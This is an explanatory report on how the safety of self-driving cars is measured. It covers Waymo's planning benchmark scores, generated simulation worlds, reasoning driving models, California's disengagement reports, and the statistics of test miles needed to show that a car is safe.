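For each scene, human raters scored three possible five-second paths. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A model gets the rating of a path if its own plan stays close enough to it. At 25 mph or more, that means being within 7.2 m along the road and 1.8 m to the side after five seconds. Beyond those limits the points fall quickly:

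points = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the model's deviation divided by the permitted deviation, in whichever direction gives the larger ratio. Suppose a plan matches a 10-point path after three seconds but is 2.7 m to the side of it after five. Then d is 1.5 at five seconds, the plan gets 3.2 points for that moment, and its average is 6.6. The minimum score for a scene is 4.

The best result has improved only slightly in sixteen months. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a model that handles both images and text. *DriveMA* (2026) passed it in May 2026 with another model of that type. In October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported the highest score, using Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to that score in November without a language model. Its planner first generates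 possible paths, then examines the parts of the camera images that each path would cross.

| System | Date | Language model | Score on the test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | June 2025 | Yes | 7.986 |
| DriveMA | May 2026 | Yes | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | October 2026 | Yes | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | November 2026 | No | 8.110 |

A score of 8.1 is hard to interpret. Rowe and colleagues found that Waymo's recorded driving scored only 8.13 on the validation scenes, which are separate from the test scenes. Part of the gap between the best models and a perfect 10 may therefore reflect disagreement between the raters and whoever drove. The average can also hide bad failures, because no scene scores below 4. A planner that scored 10 in 68 per cent of scenes and was hopelessly wrong in the rest would still average 8.1.

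Scores vary by category. The smaller DriveMA model gets 8.060 overall but 7.251 on the "Spotlight" scenes, which people picked by hand for their difficulty. GGDriver gets 8.768 for construction, its highest score among the four categories that Sun and colleagues list. In the same year, Waymo's cars, which run different software, kept entering closed freeway lanes. A high average score for construction would not rule out such failures, because a model could still occasionally plan a path straight through the cones.

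The test is also open-loop, meaning the model proposes a path but never drives it. The test therefore misses how small errors can build up when a car that drifts 20 cm too far left has to plan its next move from there. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that realistic sensor simulation would have cost too much.

### Generated driving worlds

Waymo has such a simulator for its own use. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a world model, a network that generates the camera images and lidar measurements a car would receive driving through an invented scene. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, or rearrange the roads, signals and other road users. They can also start from a recorded drive and change what the car does, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead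 instead of yielding. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulated scenes.

With the model, Waymo no longer depends on what its own fleet has encountered. The published examples include tornadoes and elephants, which its cars have presumably seldom recorded. According to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the company expects the model to help it expand into more markets.

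But engineers still have to think of a situation, such as the elephant, before they can generate it from a written description. People tend to imagine spectacular things, while the failures in Waymo's recalls involved cones, water and school buses. Variations on a recorded drive have less of this problem because they start from something that really happened. In one of Waymo's examples, the simulation follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver before it switches to generated images. Even in these variations, the generated road users may not behave as real ones would.

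Self-driving cars can still mishandle a hazard that their developer has anticipated, such as a flood. One of the scenes Waymo published in February showed a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. In April, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep and drove into it anyway. Waymo has not said whether it trained its cars on generated floods. If it did, realistic images would have helped only if the training also taught the car to stop. Waymo's February announcement gives no figures for any effect on crashes or other failures on the road.

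### Driving models that reason in words

Another approach is to have the model interpret unfamiliar scenes. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia system that writes a short explanation of its next move before planning a path. At a building site, for example, it might write that it is moving right to avoid the barriers. A second network then uses the images and the explanation to produce the path. Models that combine images, text and driving in this way are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

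Nvidia trained the system on 700,000 video clips with explanations that tie each driving decision to something visible, such as a stop sign or an approaching car, and compared it with a similar model that only planned paths. On difficult recordings, the best of the system's six proposed paths was on average 0.87 m from the one actually driven, compared with 0.99 m for the other model, an improvement of 12 per cent. On ordinary recordings, the improvement was about 5 per cent.

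Nvidia also tested both models in simulation, on 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent. Nvidia reports this as a 25 per cent reduction, but one percentage point of 75 scenes is less than one scene, and the error ranges overlap widely. The distance driven between at-fault events hardly changed. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the simulation could not show how they would have reacted.

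A model can give an explanation that doesn't match how it drives. When Nvidia rewarded the model only for good explanations, their average grade from another model rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the paths matched the explanations less often and strayed further from the recorded driving. Nvidia had to add a separate reward for paths that matched the explanations. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that existing driving tests don't directly check whether the written reasoning explains the path. *VLADriveBench* (2026) raises the possibility that explanations "merely decorate" what the car does.

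Seo and Joa tested whether Alpamayo 1.5's explanations help it drive by deleting them before the model planned its path. In 300 simulated scenes, the model finished without leaving the road or causing a crash 252 times with its explanations and 243 times without them. They ran each scene once, so the difference of nine could be due to chance. But in an open-loop test, which compared planned paths with recorded driving, the model did slightly better without the explanations.

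The explanations are often wrong, too. Seo and Joa cite research in which fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene, so they trained a small controller that sets how strongly the explanation influences the path at each planning step. With the controller, the model passed 262 of the 300 scenes and caused 7 crashes, down from 13.

Writing explanations also takes time, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that a correct decision may come too late if a pedestrian suddenly steps out. Alpamayo-R1 ran on a real car with a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels 1.8 m. Nvidia reports that the model drove successfully in a city. Those road tests show that it is fast enough to drive, but not that it handles rare situations better.

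### Does general knowledge carry over to the road?

The argument for large models is that they can learn things from other sources that driving logs could not teach them. A person who has never met an elephant on a road still knows that it is heavy and may move suddenly, and a model trained on a great deal of text and video may have learned this too. If so, one model could handle thousands of situations that would otherwise each need their own recordings and fixes, which would largely answer the heavy-tail argument.

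Rowe and colleagues trained one version of their model on Japanese driving alone, and it scored 7.74 on Waymo's American validation scenes. A version also trained on Waymo's data scored 8.12, which fell to 7.94 without the written descriptions in its training data. In Nvidia's tests, a model with 7 billion parameters made errors 11 per cent smaller than one with half a billion.

Other results suggest that general knowledge helps little without driving training. Rowe and colleagues started from a general-purpose model that scored only 5.59 before any driving training, and a larger model from the same family scored 5.40. Having the trained model reason in words while driving did not help. GGDriver, which is small and has no language model, beat every language-based model in Sun and colleagues' comparison, which did not include Seo and Joa's result.

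More recordings may not make up the difference. In Nvidia's tests, error fell by 13 per cent when the number of training clips rose from 100,000 to 500,000, but by less than 1 per cent more when it rose to 2 million. Nvidia kept the amount of training fixed and tested mostly on ordinary driving, so the extra clips may have helped more with rare scenes than these results show.

Evidence from real roads is scarcer and less encouraging. Waymo's June 2026 update improved how well its cars recognized construction zones, but they still entered closed freeway lanes 11 times that autumn. An update aimed at one problem doesn't test general knowledge, because engineers have already found the situation and trained for it. A better test would be to leave all school buses out of the training data, then count how often the model passes a bus whose stop arm is out.

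## What did California's disengagement reports record?

Companies publish little about how their self-driving test cars perform on real roads. But from 2014 until it changed its rules in 2026, California required every company testing such cars on its public roads to report its disengagements each year. Claims Journal (2020) called the self-reported figures a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public.

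### What companies had to file

Under the September 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies had to start keeping records when the DMV issued them a testing permit, whether for cars with a test driver or for driverless ones. Each annual report covered December to November and was due on 1 January. A company's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to 30 November of the following year, so a company that got its permit in January 2024 had until 1 January 2026 to submit its first report.

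For each disengagement, the company had to state whether the car was capable of driving without a driver, whether a driver was on board, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. The company also had to describe the circumstances that caused it, including weather, road surface, traffic, construction and emergencies, in enough detail for "a non-technical person" to understand.

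Companies listed their mileage separately, by vehicle and by month but not by type of road. The reports therefore show how many disengagements happened on freeways, but not how many happened per freeway mile. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025), the largest recent study of the reports, found that 82 per cent of disengagements happened on streets. City streets may be harder for the cars, or the companies may have done most of their testing there.

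The early reports are also harder to compare because companies used their own formats. Zhang and colleagues had to extract the text of the 2014 to 2017 reports from scanned documents. The DMV introduced a standard template in 2018 and then began publishing the entries as combined data files.

### Which takeovers counted

Under the regulation, a switch out of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if a failure of the technology was "detected", or if the test driver had to take the controls at once to keep the car safe. For a driverless car, the definition covered deactivations needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

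On a plain reading of the rule, a test driver's switch to manual at the end of a shift did not have to be reported. An early takeover by a driver who felt slightly uneasy did not have to be reported either, unless safety required it.

The California DMV later described the same rule much more broadly. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The department's press releases fall between the two accounts. In January 2025, it described cases in which drivers "had to take over" because of technology failures or safety concerns. A year later, it wrote "other concerns" instead of "safety concerns".

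The regulation's wording doesn't support the broadest of these versions. The DMV may have been describing what companies sent in, which did include precautionary takeovers. One Uber entry from 2018, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, gives the cause as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". Companies had also complained about the burden of the reports, and California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* refers to the "overreporting" of routine deactivations, which suggests that some companies reported more than the regulation required. The department's February 2026 press release cites the rule as section 227.56, probably by mistake, since the code and the final statement both give 227.50.

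Even companies that followed the regulation closely could interpret it differently. Suppose a test driver brakes because a cyclist ahead wobbles. One company might report the takeover because the driver believed that safety required it. Another might replay the moment in simulation, find that the car would have slowed down by itself, and leave the takeover out of its report. The regulation didn't specify whose judgement counted, or whether a failure was "detected" only if the software noticed it during the drive or also if an engineer found it in the log the next day.

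These choices can change the figures a great deal. Suppose a car drives 10,000 miles and switches to manual 50 times:

- 20 times because the drive has ended or the test drivers are changing places
- 4 times because the software has detected a fault
- 26 times because the test driver is worried, including 2 cases in which a replay shows that the car would have crashed

A company that reports every deactivation lists all 50, or one every 200 miles. If it leaves out the routine switches but accepts its drivers' judgement, it lists 30, or one every 333 miles. If it also relies on the replays, it lists 6, or one every 1,667 miles. The last figure makes the car look more than eight times as good as the first does, even though the car and its driving are the same in all three cases.

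### What the reports left out

The reports covered only testing on California's public roads. The California DMV explained that companies did not have to report testing on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They also did not have to report testing of systems below SAE Level 3, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

The reports excluded cars operating under a deployment permit, so a car's problems no longer appeared in them once it moved from testing to public service. This exclusion became more important as Waymo grew. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. By the end of 2025, its whole fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week across several states, enough to cover the same distance in less than two weeks.

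The yearly totals therefore don't measure how much self-driving cars drove in California. Companies reported 9,068,861 test miles for the year to November 2023, including 3,267,792 driverless miles, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gave the next year's total as 4,498,066 miles, about half as many, including 552,895 driverless miles, 83 per cent fewer than the year before. The total rose above 9 million again in the year to November 2025.

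The DMV did not explain the fall, but it reported that nine companies had stopped testing and left the programme, and that 20 permit holders had done no testing on public roads. Some of the missing driverless miles may also have been driven under deployment permits. If a company obtained such a permit and kept its cars on the same streets, the state would record less testing even if the cars drove as much as before.

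### Miles and disengagements by company

Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives figures for three companies from the DMV's latest data. Nuro supplies the driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxi service.

| Company | Year to November | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
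| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

The three companies' 2025 mileage adds up to about 4.7 million, roughly half of the state's total. Other companies must have driven some of the rest, but the figures may also leave out some of these three companies' miles. Ward found that the DMV had published the 2023 reports as three files, one for tests with a driver, one for driverless tests and one for first-time filers, so someone who opens only the first file will miss every driverless test.

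Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure backed by Uber, used the figures to argue that Nuro wasn't ready. It said Nuro's cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention", but an average of 646 miles between takeovers doesn't show that. If takeovers came at random with that average, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

The DMV says the reports are meant to give insight into each permit holder's operations and "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that companies are hard to compare because they choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and report differently. The table shows a gap of about 94-fold between Zoox and Nuro, but the reports don't show how much of it comes from the software. Nuro's own figures for the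 two years have the same problem, since a company can change its vehicles, routes or instructions to test drivers from one year to the next.

Zoox had found 62 unnecessary lane crossings by 5 December 2025, but the table lists only 20 Zoox disengagements of any kind for the whole year. Even if all 20 were lane crossings, at least 42 crossings would be missing from the count. Some probably happened in other states or in driverless cars, where nobody on board could take over. In other cases, the test driver may have let the car finish the manoeuvre because the opposing lane was empty. A disengagement report would leave out those crossings because it counted only takeovers.

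### What studies of the causes found

Researchers have tried to work out from the descriptions why the cars failed. Kohanpour and colleagues sorted about 39,000 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022, into six classes. In an older study, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on descriptions in which three student workers had labelled causes and effects. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 at finding these, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels. In a harder test, where a model also had to put each cause into a category, the best score was 0.75.

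| Share of disengagements | Zhang and colleagues, 2014–2020 | Kohanpour and colleagues, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by the test driver | 82% | 77% |
| Cause: the test driver's own decision or discomfort | 16% | 39% |
| Cause: planning | 23% | 17% |
| Cause: control | 25% | 16% |
| Cause: perception | 14% | 10% |
| Cause: other road users or surroundings | 6% | 16% |
| Cause: hardware, software or the system in general | 10% | 2% |
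| Cause: position and map | 3% | No such class |
| Cause: other | 2% | No such class |

The percentages for Zhang and colleagues come from the 9,511 disengagements that they sorted by both cause and initiator.

Both studies found that test drivers started about four in five disengagements. But Zhang and colleagues traced more than 75 per cent of all disengagements to the automated system, including most of those that drivers started. Drivers started 97 per cent of the disengagements attributed to control, but only 65 per cent of those attributed to planning. A plausible reason is that software can easily detect some planning failures, such as the one in a 2019 Apple entry, "Motion planning timed out". If a car brakes too hard or drifts in its lane, the software may not detect a problem, and the driver has to react.

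The share of disengagements attributed to the driver's own decision more than doubles between the two studies, but the samples differ too much to show that drivers became more cautious. Zhang and colleagues left out Apple and Uber because those companies repeated the same descriptions, and also removed descriptions of fewer than five words. Kohanpour and colleagues included 7,696 disengagements from Apple, almost a fifth of their total. If all of those were attributed to the driver's own decision, leaving Apple out would reduce that share from 39 to 24 per cent. Some of Apple's entries named a technical cause, so the true effect is probably smaller.

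A few companies also account for most of the later sample. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz filed 61 per cent of its disengagements. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, which Claims Journal named in 2020 as the leaders in test mileage and miles per disengagement, together filed less than 4 per cent. Pooling the reports gives most weight to the companies whose test drivers took over most often, or that reported most freely. The shares in the table are therefore weak evidence about the cars that later carried the public.

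Neither study has a separate class for prediction, but Ward's analysis of the 2023 reports does. It attributes 1,926 of 6,584 disengagements, or 29 per cent, to incorrect predictions that led to a poor motion plan. In the older classifications, the same events might have counted as planning errors or as the fault of other road users. A rise in the share of disengagements attributed to prediction from one study to the next could therefore come entirely from the choice of labels.

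Ward's figure of 29 per cent could largely reflect one company's habits. The 6,584 entries contain only 312 different descriptions, because each company tended to follow its own template. Ward grouped these descriptions and counted each one as many times as companies had filed it, so a sentence that one company pasted into a thousand rows would count as much as a thousand separate accounts. The groups are also hard to tell apart. Three of the eight have names that refer to navigation, and the largest, "Safety Protocol Deviations", holds about 54 per cent of all disengagements.

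### Rare or ordinary?

None of these classes shows how unusual the situation on the road was. Suppose a test driver takes over on four occasions:

- the car won't pass a double-parked van
- it swings too wide on a right turn
- it heads for a gap between cones
- it tries to overtake a patrol car during a traffic break

A company could accurately record all four as a "planning discrepancy". The van and the turn are routine for human drivers, but many drivers have never encountered a traffic break. The label identifies which part of the software went wrong, but not the situation the car was in.

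The cause given in a report may not identify the right part of the system. If perception misses two cones in a row, the planner will treat the space as a gap and choose a path through it. An engineer who looks only at the path will blame planning, while one who traces the error further back will blame perception. Planning comes late in the chain, so errors from earlier steps carry into it. Ward found eight combinations of causes in the 2023 descriptions that named more than one, and six included a problem with the motion plan.

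Longer entries often had the same fault. In one from 2023, the driver judged the car to be too close to the edge of the road or lane, and the cause is listed as "object, lane detection or other issue". The entry also notes that the roads were dry and the weather was not bad, so it covers several of the points in the regulation, but the problem could have been a parked lorry, a faded line or a mattress on the road. Ward also cites Anderberg and Olsson, who tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into simulated test scenes and found that the descriptions were very repetitive and often had too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

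The reports gave total miles but not how often cars met a particular situation, so even a better description of the situation would not show how rare it was. If a company reported ten takeovers at double-parked vans, for example, that could be half of the 20 such vans its cars passed that year, or one in 2,000 if they passed 20,000.

The templates would also mislead anyone who tried to measure the long tail with the Good-Turing estimate, because a company could have filed a thousand different problems under the same few words. The estimate takes the share of events that are the only ones of their kind as the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. With 312 different descriptions among 6,584 entries, fewer than 5 per cent of the entries can be one-offs, so the estimate would be below 5 per cent. That is the chance that the next entry has a new description, and the chance that it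 involves a new problem could be higher.

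## Does a low disengagement rate show that a car is ready to drive alone?

California's reports contain little about causes, but they do list test miles and disengagements. Dividing the first by the second gives miles per disengagement, which became the usual way to rank self-driving companies. The reasoning is that test drivers take over when the car is about to make a mistake, so a car that goes further between takeovers makes fewer mistakes. By that reasoning, a car no longer needs a driver once takeovers are rare enough.

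Much of the press treated a low disengagement rate as a sign that a car was ready to drive alone. When the 2020 figures came out, Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, called Waymo and General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse". Waymo had driven 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise 28,520. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* suggested that Waymo could be approaching the safety of an average human driver.

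Waymo and Cruise have each both promoted and dismissed the disengagement rate. Waymo (2019) published its rate of one disengagement per 11,017 miles and wrote that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". A year later its rate had improved to one per 13,219 miles, but Waymo said that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities, as Claims Journal reported. Cruise moved in the opposite direction. In January 2020 its co-founder Kyle Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service. In February 2021 another Cruise executive wrote that the company was proud of its rate of 28,520 miles per disengagement, according to Detroit News.

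### Easy miles and late takeovers

Suppose a car needs a takeover every 500 miles on crowded city streets and every 20,000 miles on freeways. If its developer splits 20,000 test miles equally between the two, it can expect about 20 takeovers, or roughly one every 1,000 miles. If 18,000 of those miles are on freeways instead, it can expect about five, or roughly one every 4,000 miles. The takeover rate falls by about three-quarters even though the software is the same.

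The reverse may have happened to Waymo. It reported 21 disengagements for 2020 and 292 for 2021, according to Hawkins in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*. The 2021 rate was 0.126 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 7,900 miles, nearly four times the 2020 rate. Waymo cited a new vehicle. An analyst quoted in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts* pointed instead to Waymo's increased testing in San Francisco, which has dense traffic and many cyclists, and remarked that "not all miles are equal". We can't tell from the reports which explanation is right, because companies did not list their mileage by type of road. Waymo went on to run the largest driverless service in the country, so its worse rate in 2021 was a poor predictor of its later progress.

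Apple's test cars averaged one mile per disengagement in 2018 and 118 miles in 2019, while the company sharply cut its test mileage. A change in routes, or in what Apple counted as a disengagement, seems more likely than a hundredfold improvement in the software within a year.

The disengagement rate also depends on the test driver. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, wrote that companies train test drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a guide to safety arguments written for Britain's defence laboratory, note that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if the software hasn't changed.

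Test drivers can become worse at their job as they come to trust the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that better software probably makes drivers less aware of the road and slower to believe that they need to step in. In California's early reports, drivers took an average of about 0.85 seconds to respond to an alert from the car, and researchers expected that time to lengthen as drivers relaxed. A falling disengagement rate could therefore mean that the car has improved or that the driver is paying less attention.

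A driver can also keep the count down by waiting longer to take over. If a cyclist ahead wobbles, a driver who waits two more seconds at 30 mph travels another 27 m before acting. Often the car will slow down by itself in that time and the company has nothing to report, but when it doesn't, the driver has less room to prevent a crash. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before he ran Aurora, told Claims Journal that if the public judges a company by its rate, drivers feel pressure not to switch the system on at difficult moments. The hardest stretches of road are then missing from the reported mileage, along with the takeovers they would have caused.

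### What would the car have done?

The rate gives the same weight to a takeover after an uncomfortable bit of braking as to one that saves a pedestrian's life. It also leaves out dangerous moments that neither the car nor the driver noticed and that ended well by luck. Zhao and colleagues name both problems in arguing that the disengagement rate "is not a safety indicator". An invented comparison of two cars shows how much they can matter:

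| | Car X | Car Y |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 45 | 2 |
| Necessary takeovers | 5 | 8 |
| Dangerous moments that nobody noticed | 1 | 4 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous moments in total | 6 | 12 |

Car Y's rate looks five times as good, but it gets into danger twice as often. Without a driver, only the last row matters.

To estimate that row, a company can replay each takeover in simulation. Engineers load the recording up to the moment the test driver took over, then leave the software in control for several more simulated seconds. Templeton lists what they may find. The driver may have worried about nothing, or another road user may have been at fault. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous that would have hurt nobody that time, such as drifting out of an empty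 lane. Or it may have been about to hit something, in which case the engineers have to estimate how badly.

These replays need simulated drivers who react, as does any replay in which the car departs from the recording. Suppose the test driver brakes because a car is coming out of a side street at 11 mph and is 7 m from the lane. In the replay the self-driving car carries on, so the engineers have to assume how quickly the other driver would have reacted. If she brakes moderately after half a second, she stops 1.4 m short of the lane. If she takes a full second, she stops 1.1 m inside it. A half-second difference in the assumed reaction time can therefore determine whether the takeover is classed as unnecessary or as having prevented a crash.

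Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, make the same point about automatic safety monitors that can override a car's plan. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake, and a simulation of what would have happened otherwise depends on its model. They also find that when records count a monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even assessors who try to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. California's disengagement counts are even less detailed, because they mix justified takeovers with false alarms and leave out missed dangers.

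Bloomfield and colleagues report that, in simulations by Google and Waymo, about one in five driver-started takeovers appeared to have prevented a collision. They put the lowest disengagement rate in 2019 at 76 per million miles. If drivers had started all of those disengagements, and one in five had prevented a collision, the cars would have had about 15 collisions per million miles on their own. For American cars in general, they give a rate of 4.7 crashes per million miles.

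This estimate is very rough. A simulated collision may be a scrape that a human driver would never report. One company's share may also not apply to another, especially as some companies leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary. But without a conversion like this, nobody can compare a disengagement rate with human driving, and California's reports did not include the replays.

### Takeovers that ended in crashes

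Another test of the metric is to look at actual crashes. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) examined 168 crashes reported to the California DMV from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the crash or until a takeover just before it. They matched the crashes to disengagement reports where they could. A disengagement came before 41 of the crashes, about a quarter.

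| Reason for the disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Test driver's precaution | 19 |
| Another road user's reckless behaviour | 16 |
| Unwanted movement by the car | 3 |
| Planned as part of a test | 2 |
| Test driver's error | 1 |

Song and colleagues attributed none of the 41 disengagements to a problem with perception, hardware or software. This result depends partly on their categories, because an unwanted movement by the car could also count as a planning error. Some of the disengagements were missing from the companies' annual reports, so the researchers took the reasons for those from the crash reports.

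In 28 of the 41 cases, the collision came immediately after the takeover, before the driver could do anything else. The sample can't show how well takeovers work, because crash reports leave out takeovers that prevented a crash. But it does show that a precautionary takeover can come shortly before a crash, so a company that dismissed all its precautionary takeovers as noise would discard useful evidence.

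Very few takeovers end in a crash. Song and colleagues cite two earlier counts, one of which found a crash after 0.8 per cent of disengagements and the other after one in 178. The low share might mean that most takeovers were unnecessary and the car could almost do without its driver, or that test drivers were good at preventing crashes and the car would be dangerous without them.

Companies' crash rates don't follow their disengagement rates closely either. In 2019, Waymo and Cruise had similar disengagement rates, with 13,219 and 12,221 miles per disengagement. But over the five years that Song and colleagues studied, Cruise had 67 crashes per million test miles and Waymo had 15. Apple, whose test drivers took over every 118 miles in 2019, had 11 per million.

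These figures are not a safety ranking of the companies. Apple's crash rate comes from a single crash, Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, and in 92 per cent of the crashes another road user ran into the self-driving car. Song and colleagues also warn that the crash rates don't show how the systems would perform alone, because test drivers were still stepping in. But two companies with nearly the same miles per disengagement had crash rates that differed more than fourfold, which should not happen if miles per disengagement measured safety well.

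### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a company solves these problems by counting only takeovers that prevented a crash and testing on the same roads that its driverless cars will use. If its car then completes 100,000 miles without such a takeover, the company still can't claim that the car never fails, because a fairly unreliable car could also do this by chance.

If an event has probability p in each mile, the chance of getting through n miles without one is

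(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If an event happens at an average rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. After n miles without an event, the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence is therefore about 3 ÷ n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100,000 miles without an event, that rate is about one event per 33,000 miles.

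A car that crashes on average once every 33,000 miles has a 1 in 20 chance of driving 100,000 miles without a crash. If twenty companies each tested such a car over that distance, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them reported no crashes, and a newspaper that ranked the companies by crash rate would put that one first.

A rate based on a few disengagements is nearly as uncertain as one based on none. Waymo's 2020 figure of 29,945 miles per disengagement came from only 21 events. At 95 per cent confidence, the underlying rate could have been between one per 20,000 miles and one per 48,000, so Waymo's 5 per cent lead over Cruise that year could easily have been due to chance.

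### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Fatal crashes matter most, but they are the hardest to measure because human drivers have so few of them per mile. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, calculates that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least that safe. This figure comes from the rule of three again, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

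A single death would increase the required distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. If a car's true death rate were 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50 per cent chance of showing that the car's rate was lower.

The number of years needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in six weeks. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one participant accepted RAND's arithmetic but asked why RAND assumed only 100 vehicles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's present fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months but would need 24 years to cover 5 billion. Waymo drives those miles with passengers and without test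 drivers, so the evidence on deaths that should inform the decision to let the cars drive alone arrives only after that decision has been made.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare a car with human drivers on them. Based on RAND's figures for human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. Waymo alone drove 3.3 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. But for many of those miles, a test driver was ready to step in, and a clean record with a driver on board shows only that the car and the driver are safe together.

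Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, concludes that validating a self-driving fleet's safety from fatal crashes typically takes only millions of miles, though in Sweden it would take 1.9 billion because fatal crashes are already so rare there. Young's estimate may not be far from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Young is clearly more hopeful about real-world data than they are.

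Zhao and colleagues object that RAND's method ignores everything that engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. If a simple, well-verified safety system can stop the car whenever the main software fails, the engineers have reason for some confidence from the start. The researchers' approach takes that confidence as an input and then makes the most pessimistic assumption that is consistent with it. With no deaths in testing, that means placing all the remaining doubt on a car only just worse than the target, because such a car is the hardest to expose by driving. The miles needed for 95 per cent confidence are then

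miles = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Here p is the human death rate per mile, ε is a much lower rate that the developer was aiming for, and θ is the confidence, before any road testing, that the car has achieved it. If the developer was aiming for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, the formula gives these distances:

| Confidence before road testing | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
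| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Strong evidence from design and simulation can therefore cut the required driving by three quarters, but weak evidence makes the task harder than RAND calculated. Even the best case in the table requires about 20 times as many miles as Waymo's Californian test cars drove in 2025, and the developer must first justify being 90 per cent sure that its car is 100 times safer than a human driver.

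### Software that changes during the test

These calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout, but developers update their software constantly. If a company drives its 100,000 event-free miles with four successive versions, 25,000 miles each, the version it wants to release has driven only 25,000 of them. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a true rate as high as one event every 8,300 miles. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that road tests support a claim about reliability only if all the miles come from the same version of the software.

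Engineers can use miles driven with earlier software versions if they know how the versions are related. For example, they can fit a software reliability growth model, a statistical curve that describes how failures become rarer as developers fix faults. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The models' forecasts help a company plan its next round of testing.

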